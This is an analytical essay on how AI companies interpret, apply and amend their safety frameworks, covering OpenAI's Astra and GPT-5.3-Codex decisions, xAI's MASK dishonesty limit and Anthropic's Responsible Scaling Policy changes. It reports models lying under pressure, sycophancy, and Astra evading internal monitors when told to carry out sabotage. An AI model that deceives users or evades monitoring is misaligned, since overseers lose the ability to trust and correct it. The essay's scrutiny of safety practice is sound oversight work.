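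The pressure continued in the factory after the approval. In June 2018, Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 plant, warned Boeing's leaders that exhausted employees were making mistakes and urged them to pause production. Pierson later testified that when he said the military would stop in such conditions, the head of the 737 program replied that the military was not a profit-making organization. Boeing kept the line running. The company said that no investigation had linked conditions in the factory to the crashes. Pierson's warning was about production, so it is not evidence about the review of MCAS.

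Under a May 2022 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, Twitter had to assess privacy and security risks before it introduced new or changed products. Elon Musk bought the company that October and wanted a new version of its paid subscription, Twitter Blue, within days. It launched on November 9 and gave a verification check mark to anyone who paid $8 a month. According to a 2023 Justice Department court filing, former employees testified that the launch was so rushed that Twitter did not follow its normal privacy and security review.

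Platformer reported that Twitter's trust and safety team had still managed to assess the risks, and had warned before the launch that people would pay for the check mark to impersonate others. People did so at once, and a fake account for the drugmaker Eli Lilly announced that insulin was free. Twitter suspended the new subscription within two days. The hurried review had found the main danger, but the team had no time to build a defense, and the people in charge launched anyway.

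X, formerly Twitter, accused the FTC of bias and asked a court to end or change the settlement. The court refused in November 2023. Bias at the FTC would not, in any case, rebut the employees' sworn testimony about the review.

### Is calendar time the wrong measure?

AI companies can reasonably reply that a computer can run thousands of tests overnight, so a week of testing in 2026 may produce more evidence than a month did in 2022. They can also test a model while it is still in training, so the days before launch may be only the last part of a much longer evaluation.

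Counting only the days that outside testers had would leave out other evidence that OpenAI gathered before releasing Astra. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company used other AI models to attack Astra and repeated tricks that had worked in earlier rounds of testing. In one set of tests, half the attacks came from a model that OpenAI had not used to train Astra's defenses, so Astra could not pass just by recognizing familiar tricks. OpenAI also restricted its staff's use of Astra at first, before making it widely available inside the company.

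But someone still has to notice when an automated test goes wrong. On September 22, 19 days after releasing Astra, OpenAI corrected its published scores on a health benchmark because it had set up the evaluation incorrectly. The same kind of mistake could affect a test that decides whether a model is safe to release, though this one did not decide that for Astra. Automated tests also missed the sycophancy in the 2025 GPT-4o update, though some human testers had sensed it.

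Later changes to a model can undo the results of tests run during training. SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 had lost a protection that earlier models had, and OpenAI would have missed this if it had relied on the old scores. Tests on training snapshots are most useful for learning early what a model can do, but the company still has to check the safeguards on the version it will release.

A company that makes the reply should be able to support it with records it already has.

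| The company's claim | Records that would support it |
|---|---|
| Automated tests replaced slower manual work | Results from models tested both ways, including the dangers each method missed |
| Testing began during training | The date and version number of each test, and a list of later changes to the model |
| The short period was long enough | A test plan written before the period began, with a reason for every test that testers dropped |
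| People checked the results | The number of test records that staff read, and the faults they found |
| The decision followed the evidence | The times of the last result, the report's delivery and the decision |

The quickest check is to compare when the leaders approved the launch with when the final test results arrived. If they approved it at noon and the results arrived that evening, those results could not have influenced the decision. A reviewer should also compare the planned and actual dates of the company's last 10 or so launches. If safety findings never delayed a launch, the reviewer should look for one in which testers asked for more time and find out what answer they got.

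## Whether the result was read against the threshold as written

The wording of a threshold often leaves room for more than one answer about whether a test result crosses it. A company that would lose weeks of work if its model crossed the threshold has a reason to find that it did not. Gallagher reports that one of the designers of Anthropic's safety policy has acknowledged this pressure. A reviewer should start with the wording in force on the day of the decision, because the company may later explain the threshold differently.

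### Where judgment enters

The examples below come from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), which Elon Musk's AI company published that August.

| Source of doubt | Example | How it can change the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| An undefined word | OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity refers to "reasonably hardened targets" | Someone can dismiss a successful attack because the target was too easy |
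| The choice of test | xAI requires an answer rate below 1 in 20 on "restricted queries" | A filter may stop plain requests but miss disguised ones |
| A missing error margin | xAI requires a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 | Scores of 49% and 51% may reflect the same behavior |
| "And" or "or" | OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity has two conditions joined by "or" | Someone who reads "and" will clear a model that meets only one |
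| The kind of product | xAI applies its limits to "system deployment" | A team can argue that nobody meant the limit for its product |

The choice of test can determine whether a result meets the threshold. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's filter missed 3% of requests for restricted biological knowledge, and 20% when the requests also contained text meant to trick the filter. The 3% is below the limit of 5% and the 20% is four times the limit, but xAI had not specified which kind of request the limit covered. The 20% figure does not prove a breach, because the model might have refused some of the requests that got past the filter.

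Vague thresholds are common. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from older high-risk industries. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The study assessed only the written frameworks, so a company with a vague one may still make careful decisions, but outsiders will struggle to tell whether it has.

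Numerical thresholds are an obvious remedy. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute urged Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. Tying them to risk matters as much as making them quantitative, because xAI had a numerical threshold and it settled very little.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and "in conjunction with"

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model reached the preset scores on all three of the company's cyber tests and completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was High but could not rule it out, so it applied the rating as a precaution.

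The Preparedness Framework has a table that lists each threshold, the risk associated with it and the safeguards it requires. One requirement for a model rated High in cybersecurity is "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". These safeguards address the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company's systems.

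The safeguards column does not mention autonomy, but in the risk column OpenAI wrote that models able to get around its technical controls could, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", undermine its ability to manage every other risk. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough for something like a cyberattack.

OpenAI monitored its staff's use of GPT-5.3-Codex, but acknowledged in the system card that the monitoring could not prevent harm well enough to satisfy a formal report on internal risks. In a note, it added that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require misalignment safeguards only when High cyber capability came with long-range autonomy, which it believed this model lacked.

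The watchdog group The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own commitments. OpenAI replied that the model had completed its full testing and governance process and that its Safety Advisory Group had supported the judgment about autonomy, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode, wrote that the text "doesn't look ambiguous" to him. Gallagher reported that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, reached the same conclusion.

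OpenAI's reading is plausible. The risk column gives the reason for the safeguards, and the only misalignment risk it describes for High cyber models involves autonomy. Without that risk, the safeguards seem to have nothing to protect against. Before the dispute, ailabwatch had written that the framework "probably" requires misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use of such models.

Two other passages favor the critics. In a separate table, OpenAI proposed requiring a misalignment report for a model with long-range autonomy if it was High in any tracked category. If OpenAI's reading were right, the cyber rule would add almost nothing to that proposal. The framework also lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims the company can make to show that its safeguards are sufficient. Lack of autonomy would then be one way to satisfy the requirement, and OpenAI would have to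 supply evidence for it.

The two readings differ on who has the burden of proof. On the critics' reading, OpenAI had to show that the model could not act autonomously before using it widely inside the company, while on OpenAI's reading, the requirement applied only once someone established that it could. This difference matters a great deal because OpenAI admitted it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes.

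The available evidence was mixed. Irregular, a security company that tested the model for OpenAI, found that it completed none of a set of multistage attack scenarios. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* described continuing weaknesses in long-horizon planning. But OpenAI thought the model's results in the simulated networks suggested improved long-horizon autonomy, and US government testers saw it make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours.

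OpenAI could not rule out that the model had High cyber capability, so it assumed the model did. It also had no robust test to rule out long-range autonomy, but there it assumed the model lacked the capability. The second assumption may have been correct, and OpenAI's monitoring suggested that the model was rarely misaligned. It was still the less cautious choice, and it spared OpenAI a requirement that its existing monitoring would not have met.

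The critics' reading of the text is better, but it does not establish that OpenAI broke California law. OpenAI designated a different document as its framework under SB 53, and a reviewer would have to check when it did so. The law also prohibits misleading statements about compliance. The Attorney General's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny an investigation.

OpenAI could strengthen its case with a document from before February 2026 in which it applied the "in conjunction with" condition, such as drafting notes or an earlier decision by the advisory group. An explanation is much less convincing when it first appears alongside the result it is used to excuse. After the Hugging Face break-in, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguard.

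### xAI's limit on dishonesty

xAI's framework contained a much simpler rule. To deploy a system, the company required "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". MASK is a set of 1,000 questions that test whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. Testers first put the model in a situation that rewards a lie, then ask about the same fact neutrally and compare the answers. In one item, described in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, the model has to promote the San Diego Zoo to a tourist who asks whether it has living woolly mammoths.

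The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model holds a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it. Evasive answers do not count as lies, so a model with a 49% dishonesty rate does not necessarily tell the truth the other 51% of the time.

xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), published six days after the date on the framework, gave a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. The company said it had built the model for coding and did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant, so the results "do not currently pose serious concerns". It thought its safety training might have contributed to the rate by teaching the model to answer every query that did not clearly call for a prohibited activity.

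The framework has no exception for coding models. xAI also undercut its own explanation in the model card, where it said it ran the MASK test because customers could use the model for general chat. And it isn't obvious that honesty matters less in coding, since a model that edits files and runs commands can do real damage if it misreports what it has done.

xAI has a better defense in the framework's opening section, which describes the thresholds as ones it "may utilize". On that wording, the company never firmly promised to apply the limit. This would excuse the release, but only by making the limit useless to anyone who wanted to predict what xAI would do.

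The coding explanation could not apply to the next release, which was a general-purpose model. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (September 2025) reported rates of 47% when the model reasoned before answering and 63% when it answered at once. Customers could use either mode. Adding a short instruction to be truthful lowered the rates to 21% and 54%, but xAI left that instruction out of the version it deployed. In the card, xAI advised developers who needed truthful answers to turn on reasoning and add the instruction themselves, but did not mention the 50% limit.

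Grok 4 Fast is harder to defend than the coding model, though it has attracted less criticism. One of its two modes exceeded the limit with or without the extra instruction, and xAI gave no reason why the limit should not apply. The results also depended heavily on the test settings, so a company that wanted a passing score could report only the reasoning mode and add a sentence to the prompt.

### What a score of 49% can show

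In November 2025, xAI released Grok 4.1. Its model card gives dishonesty rates of 49% for the Thinking version and 46% for the version that answers at once, both worse than Grok 4's 43%. (Gallagher's article mistakenly calls the 49% an honesty rate.) xAI gave no error margins.

A rough margin of error can be calculated from the standard error, which is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, where *p* is the measured rate and *n* is the number of questions. For Grok 4.1 Thinking, the standard error is √(0.49 × 0.51 / 1,000), or about 0.0158. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 3.1 percentage points, in each direction, so it runs from roughly 46% to 52%.

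The interval includes 50%, so the result cannot show that the model's underlying rate was below the limit. If the true rate were exactly 50%, a test of this size would produce a score of 49% or less about a quarter of the time. The whole interval would have fallen below 50% only if the model had scored about 46.9% or lower.

| Model and setting | Reported rate | Approximate 95% interval | Compared with the 50% limit |
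|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 43% | 40–46% | Below |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% | 69–75% | Above |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 47% | 44–50% | Borderline |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 63% | 60–66% | Above |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning, told to be truthful | 54% | 51–57% | Above |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | 49% | 46–52% | Unclear |
| Grok 4.1 Non-Thinking | 46% | 43–49% | Below |

This calculation treats the 1,000 questions as a sample of all the similar questions a user might ask. xAI's rule refers to the score "on MASK", and 49% is less than half, so the result meets the rule as worded. But the score was supposed to indicate how the model would behave with real users, so the margin of error matters. xAI would have needed about 9,600 questions to distinguish a true rate of 49% from 50% with the same confidence.

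A company can avoid this problem by deciding in advance what happens when an interval includes the limit. If the rule is meant to keep dishonest models out of use, it should require the upper end of the interval to be below the limit. A rule based only on the score will let through some models that are actually over the limit, and developers can improve their chances of passing by running the test several times and reporting the best result. There is no evidence that xAI did this.

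Later scores are hard to compare with the old limit. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) used "a modified version" of MASK. xAI corrected the MASK result in its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) five days after the card's original date. Correcting an error openly is good practice, but a reviewer would need to know which figure the decision-makers had when they approved the launch.

Even a clear pass would have been little evidence of safety. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that lying on request has almost nothing to do with whether a model would pursue its own goals, and that a model may behave well because it recognizes the test. xAI acknowledged the second problem in its framework. The limit was also extremely generous, since few people would trust an assistant that lied 49% of the time under pressure. Although the breaches are only weak evidence that these models were dangerous,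 they strongly suggest that xAI's thresholds did not control its releases.

### The O-rings and the "safety factor of three"

A lenient reading does more harm when it becomes the starting point for the next one. This happened with the booster-rocket seals whose failure caused the 1986 Challenger disaster, the example of drift discussed earlier.

Morton Thiokol built each space shuttle booster in segments and sealed the joints between them with pairs of rubber O-rings, each 0.28 inch thick. The design did not allow for hot gas to damage the rings, so no erosion was acceptable. On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, gas burned 0.053 inch into one of them. Engineers cut test rings more deeply than that, found that the rings still sealed, and began to accept erosion shallower than the damage a ring had survived in tests.

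In December 1982, NASA also stopped counting the second ring in these joints as a dependable backup, then waived its own rule requiring protection against a single failure so that the shuttle could keep flying. In April 1985, gas burned through the first ring in a nozzle joint and damaged the second. NASA then formally restricted launches, but the manager of the booster project waived the restriction for each later flight, including Challenger's last.

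The night before that launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting because cold could keep the rings from sealing. Managers overruled them. In the written approval, the company argued that the rings had been shown to seal with three times the 0.038 inch of erosion found after a flight a year earlier.

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the disaster, attacked this reasoning in *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986). NASA officials had noted that erosion reached only a third of the depth at which a ring failed in tests, and had called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared the seals to a bridge designed to carry three times its expected load. The extra strength allows for heavier traffic or hidden flaws in the steel, but nothing should crack under the expected load. If a beam does crack a third of the way through,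 the bridge has no safety factor, because the design has already failed.

Feynman wrote that erosion "was a clue that something was wrong." Nobody understood why some flights damaged the O-rings and others did not, so nobody could say that erosion on the next flight would stay within a third of the limit. Thiokol had a formula for predicting erosion, but some of the measurements used to create it were twice as high as it predicted. Allowing for that would reduce the safety factor from three to one and a half, even without considering the cold.

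It can be reasonable to accept some damage. Aircraft engineers let planes fly with small cracks because they have measured how fast cracks grow and can schedule inspections before one becomes dangerous. Diane Vaughan's history of the Challenger disaster shows that the shuttle engineers also had test data and believed their analysis. But they used the tests to set a new limit without first explaining why the old one had failed.

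A reviewer can apply the same standard to an AI company that accepts a result outside its limit. The company should be able to show why the limit was wrong, with evidence beyond the absence of harm so far. xAI suggested a cause for the 71.9% score but reported no experiment to test it, and its next general-purpose model also exceeded the limit, in one mode.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI had room to interpret a threshold in its own favor when it tested Astra in the summer of 2026. Under that threshold, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

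By September 1, Astra had scored 100% on a public test of writing attacks for known flaws. The model might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI had built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In assessments led by experts, it had built the browser attack described earlier and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

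OpenAI rated Astra Critical, although a company determined to avoid the rating could have argued that a browser and an operating system were not "many" systems, or that expert-led assessments did not prove the model could work without human help. It also described the threshold slightly more broadly, as a model working "without a person guiding each step". With GPT-5.3-Codex, by contrast, OpenAI chose the narrower reading.

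The consequences were less clear than the rating. OpenAI's commitment to halt development depended on whether it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Version 2 of the framework describes safeguards for the High level in detail but contains no standard for the Critical level. In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level.

| Date in 2026 | What the framework required | What OpenAI reported doing | What outsiders could check |
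|---|---|---|---|
| August 7 | Extra safeguards during development if OpenAI forecast that a model would reach Critical | It could not rule out Critical, and paused Astra work that fell short of new security controls | The announcement and a White House official's comment |
| August 18 | The same, while the rating remained unconfirmed | Some Astra training continued, and many other tasks stayed paused | Only OpenAI's account |
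| September 1 | A halt unless OpenAI had specified safeguards to a Critical standard | It confirmed the rating and judged the new safeguards sufficient | Selected test results |
| September 3 | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk in development and use | It released Astra with stronger refusals, filters and monitoring | The system card and the model's behavior, but not the full internal case |

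The partial pause in August was defensible because OpenAI had not yet confirmed the rating. But the company was less strict than it had been in February, when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule that rating out. The same approach would have required it to treat Astra as Critical on August 7 and halt development unless it already had a Critical standard. A complete halt would also have had a safety drawback, because staff could not have continued testing Astra or its safeguards.

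OpenAI could answer that the framework requires it only to *specify* the safeguards, and that its new controls did so. It began setting out stricter controls by August 7, and on September 1 it described what protection against misuse and misalignment had to achieve. But on August 18 OpenAI was still planning to revise the framework, and its September announcements did not mention a finished revision. A reviewer would want the document that set the Critical standard, dated before August 28, when OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra.

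It is also hard to tell how much of the delay the threshold caused. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, which did not involve Astra, and gave both the break-in and Astra's results as reasons for slowing down. The clearest effect of the threshold was the pause on August 7, which OpenAI linked directly to the possible Critical rating. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reports that, according to a White House official, OpenAI voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay the release. That supports the account of a delay but does not establish which work stopped.

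The framework allowed OpenAI to release a Critical model if it found that the safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk. The main public evidence against this came from OpenAI's own release announcement, which disclosed that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's and that the model could sometimes evade internal monitors when told to carry out sabotage. The framework says that when a model can undermine safeguards, the case for those safeguards must hold up against that ability.

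OpenAI responded publicly that these findings came largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that monitoring was only a second layer of protection. The argument is reasonable, but its strength depends on how often the monitors failed and which other controls would have stopped the model. It would also help to know whether the Safety Advisory Group saw those failure rates before recommending release, and whether any member disagreed.

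## Whether the rule was changed to fit the launch

With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI kept the wording of its framework and argued about what it meant. A company can also let the same model through by changing the wording. People can then compare the old and new texts to work out what the company stopped requiring of itself and when, instead of arguing about what one text means.

Many amendments are justified. Companies wrote the first safety frameworks in 2023 with little experience of the dangers they covered, so some of the rules were bound to be wrong. It is hard to tell amendments that correct those mistakes from amendments made to let a product launch.

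### How to judge an amendment

1. Put the old and new texts side by side and mark every requirement that has gone, including any the company left out of its summary.
2. Find the next launch after the change, and count the start of internal use as a launch.
3. Apply the old text to that launch and see whether the decision would have been different.
4. Check whether the company announced the change and gave a reason, and whether it could have given the same reason much earlier.

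The third step matters most, because suspicious timing proves little if the old text would have allowed the launch anyway. The step also tests any change that a company calls a clarification, since a real clarification should not alter a pending decision.

### Anthropic's security standard and Claude Opus 4

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. The policy's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) has two sets of safeguards, one meant to stop users from getting help with weapons and the other to stop thieves from taking the model's weights. Anthropic required both for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons.

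On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security part of its ASL-3 standard. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the people Anthropic had to defend against. It now excluded all sophisticated insiders, meaning employees who had, or could request, access to the systems that process model weights. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under ASL-3.

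Anthropic gave its reasons in a changelog reproduced in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Anthropic thought the weapons danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a trick that defeated the safeguards than through theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so they added little to the risk. ASL-3 also covered models that could automate AI research, but the main worry with those was sabotage by the model itself.

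This is a reasonable argument about probabilities, though an employee who stole the weights and published them would give everyone a model without safeguards. Anthropic could also have made the argument months earlier, since it didn't depend on anything that happened in May 2025. The company may have examined the details only when it had to put the standard into practice.

The old text might well have delayed Opus 4. Holden Karnofsky (2026), who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on the policy, recalled in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some people at the company had thought ASL-3 meant stopping even skilled employees with authorized access from stealing the weights. He called this unrealistic in the time available. Others had understood the standard to be lower. The amendment either removed a requirement that Anthropic was about to miss or settled an internal disagreement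 in favor of the easier reading, and security plans from before May 14 would help show which.

Anthropic had also dropped an older promise, made in 2023, to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". According to Garrison Lovely's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025), when Opus 4 came out, the policy had capability thresholds for the next level but not the detailed warning tests promised in 2023. A spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was outdated. Anthropic now lists the change in its changelog under March 31, 2025, and explains that capability thresholds do not fall neatly into levels. But Lovely found that the main version history did not mention the change at the time, and that readers had to open a marked-up PDF to see it.

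### OpenAI's April 2025 framework

OpenAI replaced the first version of its Preparedness Framework on April 15, 2025, the day before it released o3 and o4-mini. The new version no longer tracked persuasion. Under the old one, a model was rated Critical for persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI said it dropped persuasion because it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing and thought persuasion should at least have remained a research category.

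Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI planned to deal with persuasion through its terms of service, by restricting political campaigning and lobbying and by monitoring for violations. An AI safety researcher who spoke to them anonymously thought this sensible, because persuasion is hard to test before release. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy group, worried that companies might drop risks from their safety frameworks just as their models came close to posing them.

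There is no good evidence that this happened with o3. OpenAI had rated GPT-4.5 medium for persuasion two months earlier, and the old framework allowed it to release medium-risk models. To show that the change mattered, a critic would need a test in which o3 scored high. The change did spare OpenAI from publishing a rating.

Goldman and Kahn also reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above medium risk, but would now release high-risk models with safeguards. The old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so this was a smaller change than it appears. In both versions, someone at OpenAI had to judge whether the safeguards were good enough.

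Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the new framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, and accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that the original model rarely displays, so dropping this requirement was a real loss. Adler was still glad that OpenAI had updated the framework. The new version put more emphasis on models that copy themselves or evade safeguards, and according to ailabwatch, it covered misalignment during internal use much better than before.

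The clause that drew the most anger lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards in response to a less careful rival. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, called it part of a race to the bottom. OpenAI must publicly acknowledge any adjustment, so outsiders should at least learn when it uses the clause. The clause also requires that overall risk not meaningfully rise, but this condition is weak if each company measures the increase from what its least careful rival has already released.

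### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophe unless adequate safeguards are in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed that commitment. The table compares version 2.2 with version 3.4, which keeps the structure of version 3.0.

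| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A dangerous model without adequate safeguards | Anthropic may not train or deploy it | Anthropic explains whether the benefits justify the risks, and must delay only in certain competitive situations |
| Safeguards for more capable models | Requirements for Anthropic | Recommendations for the whole industry, alongside a more modest company plan |
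| Targets for better safeguards | Set by what would make the risk acceptable | A public roadmap of "ambitious but achievable" goals |
| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months, covering some models that only staff use |
| Outside review | Expert input | Mandatory if a trust that helps oversee Anthropic requests it, or if a model can automate AI research and Anthropic has redacted the public report heavily |

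Anthropic announced the change and explained it at length. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its influence. Gallagher reported that Jared Kaplan told Time magazine Anthropic couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

Anthropic's staff reportedly began using an early version of Claude Mythos on the day version 3.0 of the policy took effect. This may be a coincidence, since Karnofsky had been pushing for the change since February 2025. The old policy, version 2.2, might have blocked that use, depending on what Anthropic then knew about the model's abilities, so a reviewer would ask for any assessment of Mythos made under that version.

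Two months before removing the pause, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy California's SB 53. Gallagher called it much thinner than the RSP because it defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. Anthropic says it wants to keep the RSP focused on the worst risks and deal with legal requirements elsewhere.

California therefore could not hold Anthropic to the pause through the framework Anthropic had designated. Even if Anthropic had designated the RSP, the law would not have kept the pause in place, because SB 53 lets a developer change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic published both on the day of the change.

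### Karnofsky's case for a softer rule

Karnofsky helped develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023 with METR, the evaluation group, and later led the work on version 3.0. He wrote that he had never seen a voluntary pause as a main goal. He wanted companies to work urgently on safeguards, try out practices that governments could later require, and build agreement about the risks. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the common impression that it had bound itself to stop.

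In Karnofsky's account, the old policy worked when its targets were difficult but achievable. The ASL-3 rules required Anthropic to make its models hard to trick into helping with weapons, and doing so took cooperation from many teams with other priorities. He believes the company would not have managed it without the policy.

People at Anthropic generally understood the next level to mean protecting model weights from state-backed attackers. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would need this protection within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide it in that time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or nearly pausing it.

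Karnofsky thought that a company pausing alone would probably do harm because of what he called a "grey zone", the potentially long period when it can no longer show that its model is safe but can't yet convince anyone else that the model is dangerous. Anthropic introduced the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Nine months later, after a large randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. If Anthropic had paused on the basis of such evidence, Karnofsky expected that governments would think it was raising a false alarm and rivals would take its place.

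The people assessing Anthropic's models therefore knew that one finding could badly damage the company with little benefit to the public. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked dangerous abilities, or that the safeguards would be ready. He did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable decisions. But he expected the problem to grow, and he warned that staff who consider a rule unreasonable will try to follow its letter instead of its spirit.

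Karnofsky's remedy was to separate the assessment from its consequences. In a Risk Report, Anthropic is supposed to describe the danger as it is, without having to prove that it met a standard. The roadmap creates pressure to improve, because missing a public goal is embarrassing. He conceded that this pressure might be weaker than the threat of a halt, and that nothing in the policy's text forces a company to write a good report.

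He also considered keeping the old rule until Anthropic had to invoke its escape clause, which covered the case where rivals ignored similar rules. He decided against it because staff would have had two incompatible plans in the meantime, and because abandoning the rule at the last moment would have taught other companies that they could drop such commitments as soon as they became inconvenient.

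### The critics

One commenter on Karnofsky's post argued that Anthropic's old policy had never made clear when the company would pause, because that really depended on whether its leaders thought pausing was a good idea. If they didn't, they could change the policy. Karnofsky had anticipated this objection in the post, writing that the revision had taken about a year of hard work, so "we can revise anytime" was a poor description. That answers the charge of carelessness, but a long internal process still does not bind the people who control it.

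Others felt misled. The same commenter recalled Anthropic employees describing the policy more than a dozen times as a way of tying the company to the mast. Another wrote that people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in this but had seen few specific examples, and said his earlier writing on such commitments had discussed escape clauses. Commenters also raised his financial interest in Anthropic through his marriage. That is a reason to check his argument carefully, though his admission of pressure doesn't make the company look good.

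One critic had warned for years that Anthropic could not achieve security against state-backed hackers in time, and remembered employees dismissing the warning. If the warning was correct, Karnofsky is right that the rule was badly designed, and the critics are right that Anthropic should not have presented it as a firm promise.

Events since February partly support each side. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI read its own rule in a way that spared it a requirement it would otherwise have failed to meet, which is the kind of distortion Karnofsky described. But he also wrote that he did not believe any leading company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. Six months later, OpenAI rated Astra Critical and paused some of its work. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted that OpenAI's framework had committed it to stopping development at that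 level. The threshold was not the only reason for the pause, but OpenAI reported the Critical rating even though its rule required it to stop development as a result.

If Anthropic's assessors were under as much pressure as Karnofsky argues, outsiders should put somewhat less trust in the company's findings before February 2026 that its models fell below the higher thresholds. Outsiders can also test his prediction that softer rules produce more honest assessments by checking whether Anthropic admits dangerous abilities earlier, and on weaker evidence, in its Risk Reports than it did in its old reports.

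### Anthropic's later revisions

Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 8, 2026. The company's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic set up to help hold it accountable.

| Version | What it tightened | What it loosened or reworded |
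|---|---|---|
| 3.1, April 2 | Noted that Anthropic may pause in situations the policy does not list | Reworded the threshold for automated AI research |
| 3.2, April 29 | Let the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Nothing listed |
| 3.3, May 26 | Nothing clearly stricter | Revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, and the rules for updates on individual models |
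| 3.4, July 8 | Required Anthropic to disclose each redaction in a public Risk Report | Narrowed the research threshold, and limited fully unredacted reports to a group of at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance |

The research threshold matters most, because a model that crosses it can trigger an outside review and, if Anthropic is clearly ahead of its rivals, a delay. A model crosses it if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic measures that pace by multiplying gains, so if more computing power and better algorithms each contribute a threefold gain in a normal year, progress is ninefold, and doubling the pace means an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a year.

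In July, Anthropic specified that the overall pace of progress has to rise for a model to cross this part of the threshold. Suppose progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI tools, but the tools kept it at ninefold. AI would have doubled the pace, since a ninefold gain is two successive threefold gains, yet the model would not cross this part of the threshold. Anthropic's reason is that a steady trend will probably stay steady, and the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. That is a fair reading of its purpose, but it means that AI could be responsible for half of all progress without the threshold being crossed. Nobody can directly observe how fast progress would have been without AI.

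Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 less than two months later. Its assessments of that model would show whether the July wording made a difference. If Anthropic put the overall pace well short of double but AI's contribution close to double, the amendment probably decided the result. Karnofsky's change reduced the consequences of crossing a threshold but did not remove them, so these revisions need the same scrutiny as the old ones.

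### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

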